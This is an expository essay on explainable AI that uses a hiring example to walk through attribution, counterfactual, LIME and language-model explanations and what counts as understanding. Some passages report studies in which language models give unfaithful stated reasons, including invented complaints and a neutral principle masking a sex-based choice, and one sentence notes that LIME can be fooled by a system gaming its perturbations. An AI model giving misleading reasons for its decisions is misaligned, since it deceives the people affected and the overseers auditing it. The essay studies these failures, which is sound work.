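# How explanations of AI systems are meant to produce understanding and serve people's goals

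## The chain from explanation method to stakeholder goal

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them, check them or live with their decisions. Many current systems are opaque, in that people can see the input and output but have little idea what happens in between. XAI researchers have developed many techniques to address this. For example, one lists the features that weighed most in a decision, and another describes a change to the input that would have altered the result. People almost always want such information for a further purpose, such as getting a fair decision, making a machine safe, or having grounds to trust or ignore a recommendation. XAI researchers usually assume that explanations serve these goals by helping people understand the system.

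Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants based on data such as their résumés and the results of cognitive ability tests. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. April applied and was rejected. She wants to know why, and especially whether her sex counted against her. If it did not, she wants to know what to change before she applies again. The hiring manager has to answer for the decision, and so needs to know how the system turns an application into a rank and when a rank deserves a second look. Sam, an outside auditor, has to check whether the rankings as a whole meet a statistical standard of fairness, for example that women and men do equally well, and whether they will keep meeting it. To fix any problem Sam finds, a developer needs to know where in the model it arises.

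No single explanation serves all four stakeholders. A note explaining that April's short work history lowered her rank may answer her question, but Sam learns almost nothing from it because one applicant's reasons don't show the rates across thousands of applicants. A table of rates for each group would help Sam, but it wouldn't show whether April's rejection was sound. The developer could use a map of the model's internal parts, which April and the manager probably couldn't read.

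### Four elements and a loop

XAI researchers commonly describe the path from an explanation technique to a satisfied person as a chain of four elements. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) label the arrows between them: an explainability approach *provides* explanatory information, the information *facilitates* understanding, and understanding *affects* the satisfaction of desiderata. Another arrow runs from the end back to the start, because people whose goals are unmet may adapt the approach or choose another.

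An explainability approach is any method or procedure that supplies information meant to make some aspect of a system understandable. In the hiring case, it might be a program that computes how much each item in April's application moved her rank. The explanatory information is what the program gives her, such as a short list with "work history" at the top. April has understanding once she has taken in the list and can use it, for example to judge whether the rejection was reasonable or predict how a changed application would fare. Researchers have since sorted such abilities into six groups. Desiderata are the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that people have regarding a system. April's desideratum is fairness, though the system could be fair without her being in a position to know it.

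Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed an early version of the model in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), and Langer and colleagues published the best-known version in 2021. Speith and Langer combined the two into the simplified chain, and *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) applied the same diagram to microchips. Because Langer worked on both the 2021 model and the simplified chain, the chain should be a fair guide to the model's outline. But these papers come from a small circle of authors, so their agreement provides little independent support for the model.

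The microchip paper uses the word "approach" broadly. Speith, Speith and colleagues list certification, open publication of designs, testing, physical analysis and manufacture at a trusted domestic plant, each of which qualifies because somebody learns something about the chip from it. They also asked 18 hardware experts, mostly designers and manufacturers, which approaches suit which stakeholders. The experts thought none of the five worked well for end users. The survey collected opinions and did not test any end users, but it illustrates how the chain from approach to goal can hold for engineers without holding for the people who buy the device.

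Langer and colleagues sorted stakeholders, the people with an interest in a system, into five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The hiring manager is a user, April is an affected party, the company is a deployer, and Sam does work similar to a regulator's. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, applied the scheme to a system that helps hospital staff decide which patients can leave intensive care, and compared stakeholder needs with the roles in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, duties fall mainly on providers (roughly, whoever develops a system and brings it to market) and on deployers. The Act has few provisions for the clinicians who use the system, though it does require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. A list of legal duties is therefore a poor substitute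 for asking what each stakeholder wants.

### Hoffman's version

Hoffman and colleagues worked on measurement for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Their account concerns a person who does a job with an AI system's help. Before seeing any explanation, the person gets some initial instruction and forms a first *mental model*, meaning their understanding of the AI system. Experience with the system, including the explanations it generates, refines this model. A better mental model leads to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance. Because the goal is appropriate trust, a user who rightly distrusts the system on some kinds of cases counts as a success.

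The explanation itself can be judged by its *goodness* and by users' *satisfaction* with it. Independent researchers judge goodness by assessing the explanation on its own, using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. An explanation can pass the checklist and still leave users unsatisfied.

Hoffman and colleagues present the whole sequence as a hypothesis. Satisfying explanations should improve performance, and performance should also depend on how correct and complete the user's mental model is. They also propose, as a primary hypothesis for XAI, that a measure of performance is also a measure of how good the mental model is. They caution against taking this for granted, citing work by Berry and Broadbent on a simulated industrial process, in which an operator could perform well with a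 limited or even incorrect understanding. If the same happens with AI systems, good performance is weak evidence that understanding produced it.

The two models differ most in their final element. Langer and colleagues left it open to any goal of any stakeholder, while Hoffman and colleagues filled it with trust, reliance and performance. Hoffman's version suits the hiring manager, whose choices a researcher could score. It suits April poorly, because she never operates the system and so has no performance to measure. She wants to know whether the ranking treated her fairly, whatever her level of trust. However, Hoffman's model includes more elements before understanding. A manager who has worked with the rankings for a year may understand them quite well without having read an explanation, and a study based only on Langer's four-element model could credit the explanations with what the manager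 learned from experience.

Even within the DARPA programme, accounts differed on the order of the later steps. In the 2018 paper, trust and performance both follow from the mental model, and trust may also affect performance. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, better mental models and better performance produce appropriate trust. This difference matters in practice. If managers should come to trust the ranking because they have seen it work, an explanation that raises their trust before they have seen any results does so before that trust is justified. The review also distinguishes several aspects of performance. A drone that has to explain itself to a user may be slower than one that does not, but more likely to complete its mission.

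### What it takes for a system to be explainable

The most detailed definition of explainability in this line of work comes from software engineering. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines, found that definitions differed on what needs explaining and to whom, and worked out a common form in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. Under their definition, a system S is explainable to an addressee A with respect to an aspect X of S in a context C if and only if there is an explainer E that enables A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information I. The information I is the explanation of X.

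For April, S is the hiring system, X is the decision on her application, and E might be a module in the applicant portal that sends her a short text, I. Chazette and colleagues found many candidates for X in the literature, including a system's reasoning processes, its internals (such as parameters and data structures), its real-world behaviour, its predictive accuracy and what it knows about its user. The developer would want the internals. A context, C, consists of a person, a system, a task and an environment, so it includes time pressure and the stakes. A manager with forty applications to clear before lunch is in a different context from the same manager preparing for a lawsuit. Whether a system is explainable therefore depends on the aspect, the person and the context. The hiring system's parameters may be explainable to the developer even if no aspect of the system is explainable to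 April.

Chazette and colleagues put understanding into the definition partly because researchers can measure it with questionnaires or usability tests. Under this definition, information that does not help April understand is not an explanation for her, however accurate it is. "Explanations produce understanding" is therefore true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still test whether the information a particular approach produces enables a particular person to understand a particular thing.

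Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare this definition with several others and settle on a looser one. The strictest definition they discuss, by Köhl and colleagues, requires an explanation to make any representative of its target group understand. Leue and colleagues require only that it contribute to understanding, since explaining usually takes several rounds of question and answer in both directions. They also allow the explaining system and the explained system to be different, each in its own context. In their running example, a smart-home app explains a coffee machine. Their definition also includes a goal, which Chazette and colleagues had left out, but an explanation can meet the definition by aiming at that goal without achieving it.

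Speith, Speith and colleagues describe goals as "downstream" of understanding, and there are many of them. Chazette and colleagues catalogued 57 qualities that explainability might affect, with the direction of each effect as reported in the literature or by a workshop of requirements engineers. For a fair number of them, the reported effects are both positive and negative. Explanations may help users make more accurate decisions, but may also lead them to agree with a system's wrong suggestions. They may save users time or take up more of it. Disclosure helps people spot sensitive data that a system should not use, but it can also expose private data or trade secrets. The catalogue records which effects are possible, but not how large they are or how often they occur.

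### Mediators and moderators

In the four-element model, understanding stands between the explanation and the goal, a position statisticians call a *mediator*: a variable through which a cause has its effect. A *moderator* is a variable that changes the strength or direction of an effect. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The moderator-mediator variable distinction in social psychological research*, warned researchers against using the two terms interchangeably.

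*Power analysis for conditional indirect effects*, a statistics tutorial, sets out the usual notation. Write *a* for the effect of the explanation on understanding, and *b* for the effect of understanding on the outcome with the explanation held fixed. The product *ab* is the indirect effect, the part that travels through the mediator. Whatever the explanation does by other routes is the direct effect, *c′*, and the total effect is the sum:

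$$c = c' + ab$$

In a made-up example, half the managers at a large firm see explanations beside the ranking and half do not. Those who see them score 2 points higher on a test of how the system works, so *a* = 2. Each further point on the test brings 3 more correct decisions per hundred, so *b* = 3. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, or 6 more correct decisions per hundred. If the total improvement is 10, the remaining 4 came some other way. Perhaps the explanations slowed the managers down and they read the résumés more carefully.

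If the explanations also made bad rankings seem authoritative, and this reduced correct decisions by 6 per hundred, the total effect would be zero. A researcher who counted only correct decisions would conclude that the explanations did nothing, when they had taught the managers something useful and misled them in equal measure. *Environmental and neurodevelopmental contributors to youth mental illness*, a psychiatry paper, makes the general point that paths running in opposite directions can cancel out, so the absence of a total effect does not rule out mediation.

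A moderator instead changes the size of an effect. Suppose half the managers have some training in statistics, and the explanations raise their test scores by 4 points but don't change anyone else's. The average gain is still 2 points. Training affects how much a manager gets from the explanations, but it isn't a step between explanation and outcome because the explanations didn't provide it. Prior knowledge, time pressure and the stakes could each moderate the effect of information on understanding or of understanding on the goal.

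Calculation alone cannot show which role a variable plays. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, stresses that mediation analysis presupposes a causal model, because a third variable may be a mediator, a moderator or something else, such as a confounder. For instance, conscientious managers may both study the system harder and make better decisions. Test scores would then correlate with good decisions even if understanding the system did nothing to improve them, and the estimate of *b* would be too high.

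With these terms in hand, the chain comes down to three questions, and the answer to each could be no.

- **Does the information yield understanding?** April may read that her work history lowered her rank and be no better able to judge the decision or predict the next one. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations can even reinforce a flawed mental model.
- **Does understanding serve the goal?** April may understand exactly why the system ranked her low and have nobody to complain to.
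- **Is understanding the route by which explanations serve goals?** Speith and Langer observe that researchers who measure outcomes such as trust generally assume so and rarely test it. An explanation might raise trust merely because it looks like a justification. Nor would a yes to both of the other questions be enough, since in the invented firm *a* and *b* were both positive and 4 of the 10 extra correct decisions still came by another path.

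## What information explanation methods supply

What April can learn from an explanation depends first on the information it contains. Some methods attach a number to each item in her application. Others describe a slightly different application that would have succeeded, retrieve past applicants who resemble her, or produce a paragraph of reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes five types of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals), simpler stand-in models, and natural-language text. Many methods produce more than one type.

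The differences are easiest to see on a system small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the company's system computes a score from three inputs:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{years of experience} + 0.3 \times \text{test mark} - 2 \times \text{employment gap}$$

Test marks run from 0 to 10. The gap input is 1 for an applicant who has had a long break from work and 0 for everyone else. The company invites anyone who scores 4 or more. April has 4 years of experience, a test mark of 8 and a gap, so she scores 2.0 + 2.4 − 2.0 = 2.4 and gets no interview.

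### Feature attribution

A feature attribution method assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. One simple way is to compare April with a reference applicant who has 5 years of experience, a test mark of 6 and no gap, and who scores 4.3. Because the formula is a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two applicants on that input.

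| Input | April | Reference | Difference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Test mark | 8 | 6 | +2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Employment gap | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | −2.0 |

The attributions add up to −1.9, the difference between 2.4 and 4.3. April would receive the last column, probably as a bar chart. She would learn from it that the gap hurt her most and that her test mark helped.

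The column does not include the threshold of 4, so it can't tell her what would have got her an interview. It also depends heavily on the reference applicant. If the reference is instead someone with 2 years of experience, a test mark of 5 and a gap of their own (score 0.5), April's attributions are +1.0, +0.9 and 0. Her gap no longer contributes to the explanation, although neither the system nor her application has changed. Both columns are correct. The first explains why April scored below a successful applicant, and the second explains why she scored above an unsuccessful one. She can't interpret either without knowing who the reference was.

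### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, usually the smallest one the method can find. Without the gap, April would have scored 4.4 and received an invitation. She would also have been invited despite the gap if she had had 7.2 years of experience. A better test mark alone would not have been enough, since even a 10 would have brought her score only to 3.0. A 10 together with 6 years of experience would have reached the threshold exactly.

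All of these statements are true of the system, and somebody has to choose which ones April sees. She can't undo a gap in her past, and although she could work for another 3.2 years, being told so may not help her much. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, describe *algorithmic recourse* as the special case in which an explanation mentions only things a person could feasibly change. They point out that predicting the result of such a change requires a reliable causal model of the world. The formula contains no such model, so it can't predict, for example, that taking a year off to study for the test might raise April's mark but also lengthen her gap.

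A counterfactual also leaves out most of the information in the attributions. For example, April cannot tell from "Without the gap you would have been invited" that her test mark was a strength.

Explanation by example searches past applications for the ones most like April's and shows her those, say three people with 3 to 5 years of experience, good test marks and a gap, none of whom got an interview. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, mentions a proposal to use this method in medicine, where doctors already justify treatments by pointing to earlier cases. The method assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. That assumption fails in April's case, because an applicant identical to her but without the gap gets an interview. April can learn from the three examples that people like her do badly, but not which of the similarities mattered.

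### Models that people can read directly

The company could also publish the formula. A model that people can follow without a separate explanation is *inherently interpretable*. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation leaves nothing out. With the formula and the threshold, April could herself compute every attribution and counterfactual above.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using only transparent models, which she argues are about as accurate as opaque ones for many tasks. Fleisher agrees that developers have a strong reason to use transparent models where this is true, but adds that many developers see a real accuracy advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. A model's size also affects how easily people can understand it. A person can check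 a formula with three terms, but probably not one with three thousand. Páez cites Zachary Lipton's observation that a linear model with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Even with the full formula, April can't answer her main question, which is whether her sex counted against her. The formula has no input for sex, but the gap could stand in for it. If 30% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a gap, it lowers women's scores by 0.6 points on average and men's by 0.2. If the proportions were equal, it would lower both groups' average scores by the same amount. The formula, April's attributions and her counterfactuals are identical in both cases, so she can't use them to tell which one she is in. The missing facts are about the pool of applicants, not the system, and Sam, the auditor, would need records of applicants'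 sex to find them. Even those records would not show why the weight is −2. The system may have learned it from managers who avoided hiring mothers returning to work, or long gaps may really predict poor performance in this job.

Bjøru and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of an explanation's *vocabulary*, the set of things it can refer to. An attribution over three inputs can refer only to those three. Researchers can add concepts that are not inputs to the vocabulary, for instance by training a small classifier to detect a concept in a neural network's internal activity. But when they are looking for a particular concept, such as sex, they have to think of it first.

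Stand-ins for sex also appear in real systems. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five large language models on Japanese-format résumés and found that they favoured women. The applicant's name carried most of the information about gender, and instructions to be fair did not remove the effect. A list of the most influential parts of such a résumé could rank the name first without mentioning sex.

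### LIME and other stand-in models

If the hiring system is a large neural network, publishing its formula will not help April, because the formula has millions of terms or more. A common response is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the network, and then to explain the simple one. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for one decision at a time. Following Fleisher's description, it would handle April's rejection like this:

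1. Make many altered copies of her application, changing the years of experience, the test mark or the gap.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the output.
3. Fit a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.
4. Report the weights of the linear model as the importance of each feature.

LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can be applied to almost any system. Fleisher retells the best-known example, an image classifier that could reliably tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background, because the wolf pictures in its training data happened to contain snow. A developer who saw only the accuracy figures would have missed this, and the classifier would have failed on wolves photographed in summer.

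Most of what LIME leaves out is the model's behavior far from the case being explained. Suppose the company's network gives the same scores as the formula, except that it doesn't deduct points for gaps when an applicant has ten or more years of experience. Nearly all the weight in April's explanation falls on copies with about 4 years of experience, so LIME's explanation shows that a gap lowers the score by about 2 points and omits the exception. This doesn't harm April, but a hiring manager who applied the same weights to an applicant with 10 years of experience, a test mark of 3 and a gap would compute 3.9 and expect a rejection, while the network would give a score of 5.9, which leads to an invitation.

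Other stand-in models imitate the whole system. For example, a developer might train a decision tree on thousands of the network's decisions. This avoids the problem of distance, but a tree small enough to read will usually get more individual decisions wrong.

### Fidelity and completeness

*Fidelity* is how accurately explanatory information reflects the system's actual decision process. *Completeness* is how much of what is relevant the information covers. "Your employment gap lowered your score by 2 points" is perfectly faithful to the original formula but incomplete. The rule "the company invites people without gaps and rejects people with them" covers every applicant but is wrong about many. For example, someone with 9 years of experience, a test mark of 8 and a gap scores 4.9 and gets an interview.

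Whether an explanation is complete also depends on the question. A developer checking the arithmetic could reasonably call April's three attributions complete, because they account for her entire difference from the reference applicant. April could not, because they contain nothing about sex.

Not all researchers separate fidelity from completeness. Some of the surveys that Dembinsky and colleagues compare treat completeness as a part of fidelity, and Bjøru and colleagues count a strategically narrowed scope as a failure of fidelity. This is reasonable, because if the company told April only that her years of experience had counted against her (−0.5), it would be telling the truth but hiding the factor that mattered (−2). The distinction is still worth keeping because inaccurate information needs to be corrected, while incomplete information needs additions that can make it harder to follow.

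Neither property can be judged from how an explanation looks. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that an explanation can look plausible without being faithful, and that an odd-looking one may reflect a problem with either the model or the explanation. When LIME highlighted the snow, the classifier might have been relying on snow, or LIME might have been misreporting a sound classifier. Someone who judged only by appearance could reject a sound model or trust a bad one. Researchers have therefore proposed many measures of fidelity. Some change the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, while others compare explanations with known correct ones on test data.

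### The rationalisation objection

LIME's linear model is not the system it describes, and some critics think this discredits the whole approach. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called such explanations "fool's gold". Their complaint was that reasons computed afterwards are not necessarily the actual reasons behind a prediction, so people come away with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the system better. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection and restates it as an argument with three premises:

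- The explanation model computes a different function from the original system.
- The explanation model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives a different output.
- An explanation with both of these properties probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

If the premises held, post hoc explanations, which a separate model computes after the fact, would not provide significant understanding. Fleisher chose this milder conclusion, that the understanding is too slight to be useful, because it is easier to defend than Babic and colleagues' claim that the understanding is fake. He grants the premises about function and faithfulness. If a simple model matched the network on every case, the company could use the simple model instead. He disputes the remaining premise.

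He argues that scientists routinely gain understanding from models that are false in these ways. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never attracted one another. A more accurate equation exists, but the simple law is good enough over a wide range of conditions, and students who learn it understand something new about gases. Biologists have explained why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by modelling the bats as pairs of players in a repeated game, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Although no such bats exist, the model captures the real pattern that sharing pays off over time when others return the favour.

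Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*, and Fleisher argues that LIME's departures from the truth serve the same purpose. A linear model is simple enough for people to follow. Setting minor inputs to zero indicates that they make no important difference, as the gas law does with attraction between molecules. And because the model stays close to April's application, it includes the patterns she can use and leaves out others that are real but irrelevant to her.

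The network that ignores gaps for experienced applicants is a fair test of the disputed premise. LIME's linear model computes a different function from that network and gets some experienced applicants wrong, but April still correctly learns that she was denied an interview because of her gap. The premise is therefore not true in general, and Fleisher seems right that nothing is wrong with post hoc explanation in principle.

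Fleisher has shown only that an unfaithful explanation can produce understanding, but a company needs to know whether the one it sends to April does. A linear model that got her case badly wrong would be just as simple, set just as many inputs to zero, and stay just as close to her application. Fleisher acknowledges that building a simple, false model is trivial, and that judging a model must depend largely on other signs of quality, such as whether it fits the data and predicts well. He also concedes that current methods have trouble here. LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and adversaries can fool some methods. Since LIME learns only from altered copies of an application, a dishonest company could in principle build a system that scored such copies by an acceptable formula and real applicants by their names.

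The comparison with the gas law is weakest for a reader like April. A physicist knows that setting attraction to zero is deliberately false, but April, seeing no bar for her name, would probably conclude that the system had ignored it. Páez, who also defends stand-in models (his term is *interpretative models*), says they must be as faithful as possible and completely open about their limitations. He compares them to a subway map, which distorts distances but has to get the lines, stations and intersections right. Passengers know not to measure walking distances on it. April would need to be told the limits of her bar chart, for instance that it applies only to applicants much like her and covers only the inputs it lists.

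Páez is more critical of LIME than Fleisher is. He thinks that changing inputs and watching outputs yields only generalisations about what the system does, which are a weak basis for predicting new cases. In his view, a person needs some grasp of how the model works inside to understand a decision. This position is hard to defend, because his own examples of interpretative models include linear approximations, and LIME produces one. Still, he is right to worry about new cases, as the hiring manager's mistake about the applicant with ten years of experience shows.

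How much falsehood is tolerable depends on what the explanation is for. Fleisher himself holds that people who lose a loan or a job are owed the moral reasons for it, and that those reasons have to be true. If a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, low income must be what led to the decision. Páez reports a middle position among philosophers, on which only the central propositions behind someone's understanding must be true. This fits April's case well. She isn't harmed if LIME estimates that the gap lowered her score by 2 points when it really lowered it by 1.9. But if LIME attributes the lower score to the gap when the real cause was her name, both the decision and the explanation wrong her.

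### A language model's stated reasons

A company can also have a large language model decide on the application and write down its reasons. April would then receive an explanation in ordinary prose and could ask follow-up questions. The first premise of the rationalisation objection doesn't apply, because the same model produces both the decision and the reasons. But the explanation isn't fitted to the model's actual outputs, as LIME's linear model is, and it will usually sound reasonable whether or not it matches the model's behaviour.

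*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three grounds for doubting that a model's written reasons for its prediction are faithful. The model generates these reasons by the same process as the prediction, without access to any information about that process. Asking for reasons may change the decision. The text may also reflect flattery, invention or bias.

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons directly, so they test for them by intervening. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a story about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, which the model judges to be generous. The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, and the model changes its verdict. A faithful explanation should now mention the secrecy. An explanation passes the test if it mentions the inserted factor exactly when that factor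 changed the decision. The same test would work on April's application if someone added and removed the gap, but it would only cover factors that someone thought to insert.

Results from tests like these are often poor and sometimes strange. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who planted hints in 445 logic puzzles for DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) raises similar doubts about models' reports about themselves, such as "I'm uncertain". These reports changed with the wording of the situation even when the model's functional state stayed the same.

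A language model may also say that it rejected an option because the option lacked something. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such claims by giving small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. He asked the models which answer they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. He then added a sentence containing the missing fact and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

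In one set of three models choosing among four answers, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect was not statistically reliable in a second set of models, or when the original models chose among six answers. Rastogi's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more when he put it in the profile the model had criticised than in one the model had not mentioned, an effect unrelated to the stated reason. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. The equivalent for April would be the system faulting her for having no degree when her degree was on the first page. These were small models answering film and family-history questions, so the percentage may not apply to hiring.

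The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on matters such as heart disease, income and which employees will leave a company. For each pair, a second language model saw how the first had answered one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the first model's explanation and once without. Their measure, *normalised simulatability gain*, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

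$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of a possible 20 points, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It also varied by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes and only 6% on moral dilemmas.

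An explanation might help with prediction merely because it is a sensible account of the task. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which counts against the view that stated reasons have no connection to the process behind a decision. But the margin is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outsiders', so a model without privileged access to the decision process could provide nearly nine-tenths of the benefit. Perhaps the explanations contain mostly good general sense about the task, or perhaps the models are similar enough to explain each other's decisions.

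These findings conflict less with the poor results than they seem to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each test relies on its own assumptions and may capture a different aspect of faithfulness, so conclusions vary across tasks and models. For example, an explanation can omit a planted hint and still improve predictions about ordinary cases. Researchers also have few established tests. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted published measures of explanation quality into 41 groups and found that only two of the groups had been applied to natural-language explanations.

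Explanations that help on average can also mislead an individual applicant. Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five of their predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. April fears this kind of explanation, in which a neutral principle hides a decision based on sex. However, this was a single example from the dataset with the worst results. In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in sex, race or age, but they were more likely to mislead when the cases differed in education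 or occupation.

One advantage of prose over a list of three attributions is that it can mention sex even if nobody listed sex as a factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for factors that affect language models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admission but go unmentioned in their reasoning. In some of the hiring tests, gender affected the decisions and the model's reasoning mentioned it, so the researchers did not count it as a hidden bias. They had to compare pairs of decisions to establish that gender had an effect, which April cannot do with only one decision.

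## What it means to understand an AI system

April may now have a bar chart, a counterfactual and a paragraph of reasons. Whether she understands the hiring system as a result depends partly on what "understand" means. Chazette and colleagues' definition of explainability includes the word but doesn't specify what it takes to understand something. Páez warns that without an answer, explanation methods have no well-defined goal. Suppose a lawyer insists that applicants must be able to understand the ranking, and a programmer replies that a new method makes it understandable. If they mean different things by the word, the method could do everything the programmer promised and still not meet the lawyer's requirement.

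They would also have to agree on what applicants should understand. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding how an AI system generates its outputs. An experienced recruiter may understand why some new employees do better than others without knowing that the system deducts two points for an employment gap, while the developer may know all about the deduction but nothing about recruitment.

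### Understanding as a state of mind

Many philosophers describe understanding as *grasping* something. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* distinguishes explanatory understanding, roughly grasping a correct explanation, from objectual understanding, roughly grasping enough of the relations that tie a subject together. Both definitions require grasping because people can hear a correct explanation without understanding it. For example, April could memorise "the gap input lowered your score by 2 points" without realising that it refers to her own break from work.

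Since "grasp" is itself a metaphor, many researchers speak of mental models instead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) quotes the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, for whom understanding "consists in having a working model of the phenomenon in your mind." Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, makes this more precise, starting from the observation that understanding a thing has something to do with being able to manipulate it. Astronomers understand planets without being able to move them, so the manipulation has to be mental. On his account, a person understands something if they have a representation of it that they could manipulate in useful ways. If April has the scoring formula in her head, she can set the gap to zero, get 4.4, and see that she would have been over the threshold.

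*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) adds a requirement of compression. It defines understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps the person predict and compress the data in it; someone understands the domain if and only if they have such a model. Suppose the manager memorises the scores of 500 past applicants. He can recite any of them but can't predict the 501st. A colleague who has worked out the three weights can recompute all 500 scores and the next one, with far less to remember.

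Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires an accurate mental model. The manager might think the network deducts 2 points from every applicant with a gap, when it waives the deduction for people with ten or more years of experience. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) does not require accuracy. It argues that a person understands a subject if they can manipulate a representation of it to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. A manager who hires only junior staff would therefore understand the system, and one who also hires senior staff might not, although they share the same false belief. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accuracy and ability as two separate scales of understanding. This seems the better way to describe the manager who hires only junior staff. He does well on ability and less well on accuracy,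 and it is useful to know both because his employer may ask him to hire a senior engineer next month.

None of this helps a researcher find out whether an explanation worked, because she can't observe April's mental model and can only ask April to perform tasks.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose describing understanding by what a person can do with regard to a system. They call this a conceptualisation, meaning an account that serves a research purpose and may miss some aspects of the concept. They grant that accounts based on inner states may be right about important parts of understanding in general.

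They judge their proposal by four criteria:

- It should draw on work in all the disciplines that contribute to XAI, so that researchers in each can accept it.
- It should be versatile enough to distinguish the kinds of understanding that different people need.
- Researchers should be able to test for it.
- It should help to show how understanding serves people's desiderata.

On the first criterion, Speith and colleagues show that many fields describe understanding in terms of abilities. The philosopher Alison Hills lists the abilities to follow an explanation, put it in one's own words and draw conclusions about similar cases. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy, which in its revised form runs from remembering to creating. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe a pilot's or operator's situational awareness as perceiving what is there, comprehending it and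 projecting what will happen next. Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation" goes from association to intervention to counterfactuals.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because teachers and psychologists, like the researcher who studies April, can observe only what people do. They would measure understanding through abilities whether understanding consisted of those abilities or only caused them.

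The second criterion reflects the different needs of April, the manager and the developer. Speith and colleagues found phrases such as "sufficient understanding" in the proposal for the EU's AI Act. Such phrases leave it unclear which of these needs a system has to meet.

The testability criterion is less neutral than the others. Speith and colleagues ask for an account that relates understanding to observable behaviour, which almost guarantees that an account based purely on mental states will do badly. This is reasonable if the aim is a tool for designing and evaluating explanations, but it means that an account of understanding as abilities could meet all four criteria and still be wrong about what understanding is.

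### The six clusters

Speith and colleagues sort the abilities into six clusters, each covering a range of more specific abilities that vary with the context.

*Recognising* means seeing what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognises the system's output when he sees that it ranks April tenth. That is all he needs to follow the ranking, and a clear display is enough to provide it. Lay people cannot recognise many of the things AI researchers produce, such as a table of correlations without labels.

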